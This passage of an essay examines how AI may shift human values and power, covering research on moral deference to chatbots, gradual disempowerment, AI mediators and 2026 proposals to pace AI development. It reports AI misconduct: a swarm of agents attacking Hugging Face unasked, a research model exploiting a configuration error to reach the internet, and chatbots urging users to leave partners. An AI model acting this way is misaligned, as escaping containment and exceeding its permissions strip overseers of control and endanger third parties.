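When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for who they were, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the drops.

Even a clear decline would not have shown that people's values were converging, since the study measured the subjects people wrote about. If a Catholic and an atheist both stopped asking a chatbot about religion, the messages would become less varied even if the two still disagreed about it. Users may also have learned which tasks the chatbot did well and stopped bringing it the others. WildChat doesn't show what people believed before they started using the site or what they discussed elsewhere, and its models are now several generations old.

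### Asking an AI what is right

Some users directly ask an AI for a moral verdict. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations, and checked the method against human ratings.

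The researchers looked for conversations with the *potential* to distort someone's value judgments because the user was handing those judgments over to the AI. In a severe case, a user might say they trusted only the AI's ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, an AI service with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases a day.

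In many of these conversations, users described an argument with a partner and asked who was right. The AI called the partner manipulative or toxic and told the user to leave, often without asking what the user wanted from a relationship. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely questioned them.

Asking for moral advice is not a sign of corruption. Someone who has doubts about a violent partner may need a clear answer, and people have always taken such questions to friends or priests. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be harmless, but think it does harm when it leads people to judgments that don't fit their own deeper values. Their measure therefore depends on people already having such values, and would be hard to apply to a teenager who has asked an AI for moral advice since childhood.

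The researchers looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user returning to express regret. In about one conversation in 5,500, they found that someone had acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Typically, the user had sent a message the AI wrote and later felt that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgments in this sample.

That is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and couldn't follow a user from one week to the next. A user whose judgment had changed also might have had nothing to complain about. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the classifier apparently did find actual distortion of value judgments, since the researchers report ratings for such cases. But users who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical.

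Users in the rated sample rated conversations more favorably than average when they risked handing over their judgment to the AI. Their approval, like that of the contented users of the grief drug, can't show whether they lost anything. But it can affect later versions of the AI, because companies use people's ratings in training. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented conversations to test a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Selecting answers with this model didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. A company that wanted its AI to leave moral judgments to users would have to train for that deliberately.

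The study measured how often people ask an AI to judge for them. To find out whether this habit changes their values, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and compare them with similar people who rarely ask, though such people might be hard to find by then.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Human values could also lose influence without anyone's values changing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. If AI takes over the work people do in these systems, that reason will weaken, even if no AI tries to seize power.

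People have money to spend mainly because their work is useful. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Firms therefore earn most of their money by selling people things they want. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would fall, and firms might earn more by supplying other AI-run firms than by selling to people.

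This could happen without anyone becoming poorer at first. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while the share that went to human consumers fell from 70 percent to 7. People could buy as much as before, but 93 percent of production would serve other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment could become absolute if AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities.

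States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues think this is part of why governments built schools and extended political rights. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and using machines as soldiers could more easily ignore its citizens. People might still vote, but the government would have less reason to respect the result.

Cultures have also depended on people. An ideology that ruined everyone who adopted it would eventually run out of followers, which roughly limited how destructive ideologies could become. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could outlast the communities it destroyed. This resembles Sotala's fear about competition, because in both cases something that used to protect human values would stop doing so.

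One reply is that new machines have usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to do more complex ones, whereas AI might eventually do nearly all mental work better than people can. Whether they are right depends partly on how capable AI becomes, and on whether customers still want human teachers, nurses and musicians when a machine could do the job.

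Another reply is that people would notice the danger and prevent it, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds, or by requiring humans to make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the politicians who would pass such laws and the voters who would demand them. Prevention would then get harder over time, which is a reason to act early, while governments still depend on people's work and taxes.

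*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. The objection matters if progress depends on institutions that disempowerment would damage. AI companies need chip factories, power stations, courts and customers. If growing unemployment led to riots or bankrupted the customers, progress could stall before people lost much of their influence. But people might not regain the influence they had already lost.

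Institutions also look after people for reasons other than dependence. Many countries support pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work again. But pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so these examples come from societies in which the people who do the work still have power. States with large oil revenues may be a closer comparison, since they need their citizens' taxes less. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions people build before such a change can survive it.

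Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about incentives, which the experiments on persuasion and writing don't test. But the two problems could make each other worse. People with less economic power would have fewer ways to resist a culture shaped by AI, and people who had learned to trust AI with their moral judgments might see less reason to keep power for themselves.

### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people to deliberate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which it talked people into them. An AI mediator is meant instead to help a group find out what its members think.

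The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group first write down their opinions on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise a draft, and the system revises it. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes a related system, reports that participants in a large British study rated the machine higher than human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements, and that the statements took account of dissenting opinions instead of simply siding with the majority.

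This is useful evidence that an AI can express a group's views in words its members accept. But 56 percent is a modest majority, and it measures which statement people preferred. They might have preferred one because it was fairer, or because it was vague enough to offend nobody. The figure doesn't show that participants understood the issue better or had reconsidered what they cared about. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the machine isn't designed to inform participants and works with people who already know about the subject.

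Some critics doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement. Volpe argues that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and points out that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around consensus. For example, if people were deciding whether to allow a drug against grief, a statement everyone could accept might leave out what the mourners most wanted to say.

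*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) allows for a looser kind of common ground, in which the group agrees on where it disagrees. For example, an AI could report that everyone in the group wants to help people whose grief never lifts, but disagrees about whether other mourners should have the drug. The group could then vote or negotiate on that point. A society that is still working out its values may find an accurate account of a disagreement more useful than a compromise that hides it.

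The Habermas Machine also has one advantage over a writing assistant, because people state their opinions before they see any of its text, which leaves a record of their views in their own words. They may still become reactive writers once they start to revise a draft, so a group could return to its first statements at the end and ask what had changed and why. The group could also limit how much and how fast the AI writes. Those limits brought AI's persuasiveness down to that of the coached debaters, so they would make it an equal participant at best.

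Slowing the AI down would make deliberation take longer, and people's time is already scarce. *Habermolt* identifies the time required as the main limitation of systems like the Habermas Machine, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. A woman's representative could take part in hundreds of discussions while she slept, but she wouldn't hear the objections that might have changed her mind. If her representative changed its position in response to them, she would have to decide whether to adopt conclusions she had no part in reaching.

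## Can the pace of AI be set by public deliberation?

People who lack the time to deliberate could let AI representatives do it for them, or they could slow AI down. By the end of 2026, campaigners, AI company employees and the heads of two AI companies had all proposed ways to slow it. They disagreed about what to slow and why, and only the campaigners' proposals would have given the public a veto.

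### What the proposals would slow, and why

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The dangers it lists include human extinction, economic obsolescence, and the loss of freedom, dignity and control.

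The Statement sets two conditions, so the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. People might refuse because they like doing their own work and running their own affairs. The Statement is therefore the proposal that best protects human ways of life, although it doesn't use that phrase.

The Statement doesn't define buy-in, however. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64 percent agreement with the Statement, while 5 percent supported the status quo. A poll like this records the opinions people already have, whether or not they have thought about the subject. A majority in favour of superintelligence might also appear later for poor reasons, for example because people had grown used to depending on AI or AI had persuaded them. The Statement also leaves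 open whether a worldwide majority could overrule a country where most people said no.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of "automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI itself carries out. They wanted to develop the means to slow this research without yet deciding to use them, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a stop or a pause.

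The letter's main reason is that people may need to slow AI at short notice to keep control of it if it starts to improve itself quickly. Fortune (2026) quotes the signatories' view that the world currently lacks the tools to do so. This is an argument for having the option to slow AI, and people who disagree about whether AI should slow down could all accept it. But the signatories addressed their request to a government, and the passage that makes the request gives the public no role in deciding when to slow AI.

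Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September. He wanted companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

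He proposed three steps.

1. Each company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

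Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This fits the earlier calculation about the grief drug, in which waiting was worthwhile only if it was likely to produce new information. It also means that the best time to wait comes late, when control is already difficult.

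Amodei's reasons for pacing AI are mostly about safety and control. He adds only afterwards that society should have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give it more time for "public deliberations". In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But his plan leaves it to companies, evaluators and governments to decide how much time those institutions get.

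OpenAI's leaders came closer to addressing the worry about human ways of life. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that preserving people's control is a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This would limit how capable AI becomes, not only how fast it develops. It resembles Yudkowsky's preference for keeping vastly superior minds out of human affairs. But Altman and Brockman also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the effect of their proposal depends largely on where the limit would be.

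A dispute that month showed how much of this debate is about self-government. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Axios had reported that leading AI executives were resisting the idea that people should leave some decisions to superintelligent AI, an idea many of Anthropic's staff reportedly accept. Amodei denied believing that people should do so. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, people should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this applies "word for word" to government by AI.

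If Amodei means this, safety can't be his only reason for going slowly, because a perfectly safe AI that governed well would still take something from people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports his denial alongside some of his earlier remarks, including a late 2024 prediction that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. Predicting this doesn't mean he wants it, and someone who expects it and dislikes it has a strong reason to ask the public before it happens.

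### What companies have actually slowed

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its restricted research environments. The agents found several, using previously unknown software flaws. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

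OpenAI decided when to stop and restart training. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

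Anthropic's delay is longer and didn't follow an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described several voluntary steps the company had taken, including delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the start was pushed back at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, while small-scale internal research continued. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred others. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading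 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

He had also said that a year or two could make a large difference, and six weeks is less than an eighth of even one year. Neither company paused to allow public deliberation, and neither pause was long enough for it. A citizens' assembly could not be recruited, hear evidence and report in 11 days.

Governments have caused delays too. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. These officials answer to elected politicians, so the public had at least an indirect part in the delays, but the officials acted on security grounds and weren't asking whether anyone wanted the models.

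Delaying training and delaying release affect people differently. When a company stops training its next model, people go on writing with the current ones and asking them whether to leave their partners. Delaying a release keeps a new system out of people's lives for a while. A slowdown in training may be the best way to prevent a disaster, but someone who mainly fears that AI will change what people care about has more reason to slow the release and adoption of new systems. Most of the 2026 proposals concern training.

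### A speed limit between generations

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. Amodei would like a law to require 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, so that people have time to study each model first.

How much this would slow AI depends on how fast AI is advancing. Suppose a company builds ten generations of models, with a 90-day wait after each of the first nine. If each generation takes 180 days to build, the waits make the whole series 45 percent longer. But if the first takes 180 days and AI speeds up the work so much that each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the last takes only a few hours. The series would then take just under a year without the waits and more than three years with them.

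| Wait between models | Ten generations at a steady pace | Ten generations, each twice as fast as the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 years | 1.0 year |
| 14 days | 5.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 60 days | 6.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 90 days | 7.1 years | 3.2 years |

The rule therefore has little effect in ordinary times and a large effect in an explosion, when people would most need it. It also doesn't require anyone to predict whether an explosion is coming. But a company could take bigger steps between waits, or describe a large advance as a small one. Waiting also limits the speed of change but not the total amount, a weakness that every rule about speed has had so far.

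Critics on both sides fault the essay. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent evaluators but thinks companies haven't given them all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to get around them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Supporters of superintelligence would have to persuade Congress to repeal that ban, whereas the Statement's prohibition would end if experts and the public agreed.

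### Rivals who might not wait

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off if they do. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1. Promises don't help, but a fine of 2 points for racing would, because a company would then score less by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival did.

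But the companies may be in a different position. If a company's leaders are afraid of what they might build, racing alone may be worth only 2 to them. The company then does best to slow down if it expects its rival to slow down, and to race only if it expects the rival to race. In that case the companies need good evidence about each other more than a fine. Amodei regards independent evaluators as the key to making commitments verifiable, and verification would be most useful if this second description is right. The gaps that thezvi describes in the evaluators' access are serious for the same reason.

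Neither version explains very well why Anthropic delayed its model without waiting for others. Amodei's explanation is a "Race to the Top", in which engineers and customers reward a careful company, so its rivals copy it. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Anthropic may also have lost little by waiting, since a stolen or badly behaved model would have been expensive. The delay is evidence that competition lets a company wait, perhaps for weeks, but it isn't evidence that a company could wait for years.

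Competition between states is harder to limit. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China while also seeking its cooperation. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve an American monopoly. That reaction was predictable, but a country that is behind does have little reason to accept limits on its pace from rivals who also intend to keep it behind.

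President Donald Trump refused a slowdown for a similar reason. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes his reply that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has nevertheless accepted some of the measures that a slowdown would need. Amodei notes that the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that a White House accord with AI companies recommends steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators. Trump's position may also matter less if Congress acts, and Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon.

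Amodei would still have objections to a pause if there were no rivals, because he also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. thezvi asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would show whether he considers a pause merely impossible or wrong in itself. If he thinks it is only impossible, people who want one should work on treaties and ways of checking compliance, but if he thinks it is wrong in itself, they have to argue with him about what would be lost by delaying.

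### Is AI's course inevitable?

Some people think advanced AI will transform society whatever anyone decides. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Some hold a strong version of the view, that the transformation is certain, and others a weak version, that it is only likely. Skeptics doubt that AI can or will do so much. Fisher and Severini argue that the two camps disagree less about how AI works than about how technology develops over long periods, which computer science alone can't settle.

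The idea of unstoppable acceleration is older than computers. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal production was doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge thought it was more certain that a technological "singularity" would come than how. Ten years later, he explained that he expected it because progress kept accelerating, intelligent machines would build more intelligent ones, and people would compete to build them first.

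Any single technology improves quickly for a while and then levels off, as steam engines did. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that progress as a whole keeps accelerating even so, because each technology gives way to another that improves faster. He traced this pattern back to the beginning of the universe and called the singularity humanity's "destiny". Bostrom, more cautiously, thought that people would probably become posthuman, but only if current trends continued and superintelligence proved possible, and he regarded neither as certain.

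Adams's failed date doesn't show that later forecasts are wrong, and AI has become much more capable since Fisher and Severini wrote, which helps the transformationalists against anyone who doubted that it could. But even if AI is bound to transform society eventually, people might still influence when, in what order and on what terms. Vinge's third reason is a prediction about how people will choose, and they can change their choices. Heritable genome editing was possible by 2018, yet by late 2026 no country's law explicitly permitted it. The comparison is imperfect, because parents of healthy children gain much less from editing an embryo than a company or an army might gain from AI. But it does show that a technology can be possible without spreading everywhere at once.

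Someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming also has a strong reason to build it before a rival does, and if enough people reason this way, they will bring it about sooner. Fisher and Severini warn of this effect, which resembles Collingridge's self-fulfilling energy forecasts. They also want to widen the range of people who count as experts. If the dispute is partly about history and human choices, engineers have no special right to settle it.

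### What a delay would cost

Delaying AI can lead to more deaths, which is Bostrom's main argument against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what would be best for people who are already alive. They will all die eventually, and he assumes that superintelligence might cure diseases and ageing. He therefore compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, which a healthy person could decline to play.

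A simplified calculation shows why this assumption matters so much. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,000 with it, unless it kills everyone at once. Building it would raise their life expectancy unless the chance of disaster were above 96 percent. But that compares building it now with never building it. Judging a delay requires comparing what people lose by waiting with the safety they gain. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, so with a 10 percent chance of disaster today, waiting a year is better for the average person if it brings that chance below about 9.3 percent.

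Amodei thinks a year or two could reduce the danger by much more than that. So someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions could still support Amodei's slowdown, as long as researchers used the time well. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He argues against a delay of many decades, such as a long reflection.

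The average also hides a conflict between generations. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, so the same delay would be worthwhile for her only if it cut the danger to about 5.3 percent. A 20-year-old's chance of dying is about 0.1 percent, so for him a cut to 9.9 percent would be enough. They could agree on every fact and still want different speeds, and unlike patients considering surgery, they can't each choose their own.

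Each of the assumptions can be challenged. Superintelligence might take decades to cure ageing, or its owners might not share the cure, and in either case avoiding a delay would save fewer lives. The calculation also leaves out people who don't exist yet. Nebel's view that nobody loses anything by never being created would justify leaving them out, but it would also support taking risks with the whole human future for the sake of people alive now.

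The sum also counts each extra year as equally good for the person who gets it, whatever she has come to care about by then. If her stake in the future depends on how connected she is to her future self, she might have little stake in someone with her name 900 years from now. But with the invented numbers above, she would have to discount the long life by 96 percent before it was worth no more to her than the short one. A better objection for a value conservative is that the total leaves out marriages, crafts and self-government, which a change could destroy even while everyone lived to be a thousand.

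MacAskill would also like slower growth, but he has lately put more emphasis on AI's character. In a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that millions of people already take advice from AI about politics and ethics, and he expects them to hand over more of their decisions as they come to trust it. A few people in a handful of companies decide how it behaves. MacAskill would like an AI that helps someone with a moral problem reflect on her own values, without telling her what she wants to hear or arguing for one moral theory. Work on AI's character would be useful however fast AI develops, needs no treaty, and could improve the deliberation that a pause is supposed to make time for. But it can't replace a pause if the danger is that companies lose control of AI altogether.

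### Asking a sample of the public

A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think if they had time to consider a question, which an ordinary opinion poll can't do. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced information, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and meets for longer, and its members write recommendations.

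Companies and at least one government have already used such methods for AI. In 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford held an online forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, participants were somewhat more positive about AI's effect on society. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. In early 2024, the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to discuss AI in the European Union.

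These exercises suggest that people without technical training can discuss AI usefully, but none of them set the pace of AI. Two were about how chatbots should behave, and a company helped organise each of those. The Belgian panel could only advise. An exercise on pace would need a question like "Should companies wait 90 days between models?" and an authority that had promised to act on the answer or explain publicly why it wouldn't. Whoever chose the question would still have great influence, because a group asked how to make superintelligence safe gets no chance to say that it doesn't want superintelligence.

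Random selection treats individuals equally but can miss whole communities. Suppose one American in a thousand belongs to a group that, like the Amish, has its own way of deciding about technology. A random assembly of 100 Americans would have only about a 10 percent chance of including anyone from that group. A sample of 1,545 would have a 79 percent chance, but one or two people would hardly affect the average. Organisers could reserve places for such groups, but they would have to decide which groups count. Even then, an Amish member who spoke without her church might not represent how it makes decisions.

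Even if a consultation is perfectly representative, the majority might choose a speed that a minority can't live with. Letting people opt out would help where that is possible. An Amish district can refuse computers, but it can't avoid a catastrophe or an economy transformed by AI. A fairer consultation would therefore ask separately what each community needs to keep its own pace, and treat the answers as limits on what the majority may decide.

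Future people cannot take part in public deliberation, although they will live longest with the result. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan its services as if they were living in 2060. These residents gave more weight to long-term needs than others who planned as themselves. Role-play of this kind can correct for impatience. It works well for planning water pipes, because people in 2060 will certainly want clean water, but less well for judging changes to values. A participant who imagines her great-grandchildren will probably assume they have attachments like hers, when the question is partly whether they should have different ones. If she instead imagines them as contented users of a grief drug, she may vote for the drug on their behalf.

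People deciding about AI can at least avoid deciding everything for their descendants. They could approve one step at a time and require a new vote before the next, as an Amish district reconsiders its rules every six months. A waiting period between models would be a natural time to vote. But a 90-day wait would give an assembly very little time to meet and report, and after a few rounds its members would have grown up with the earlier steps.
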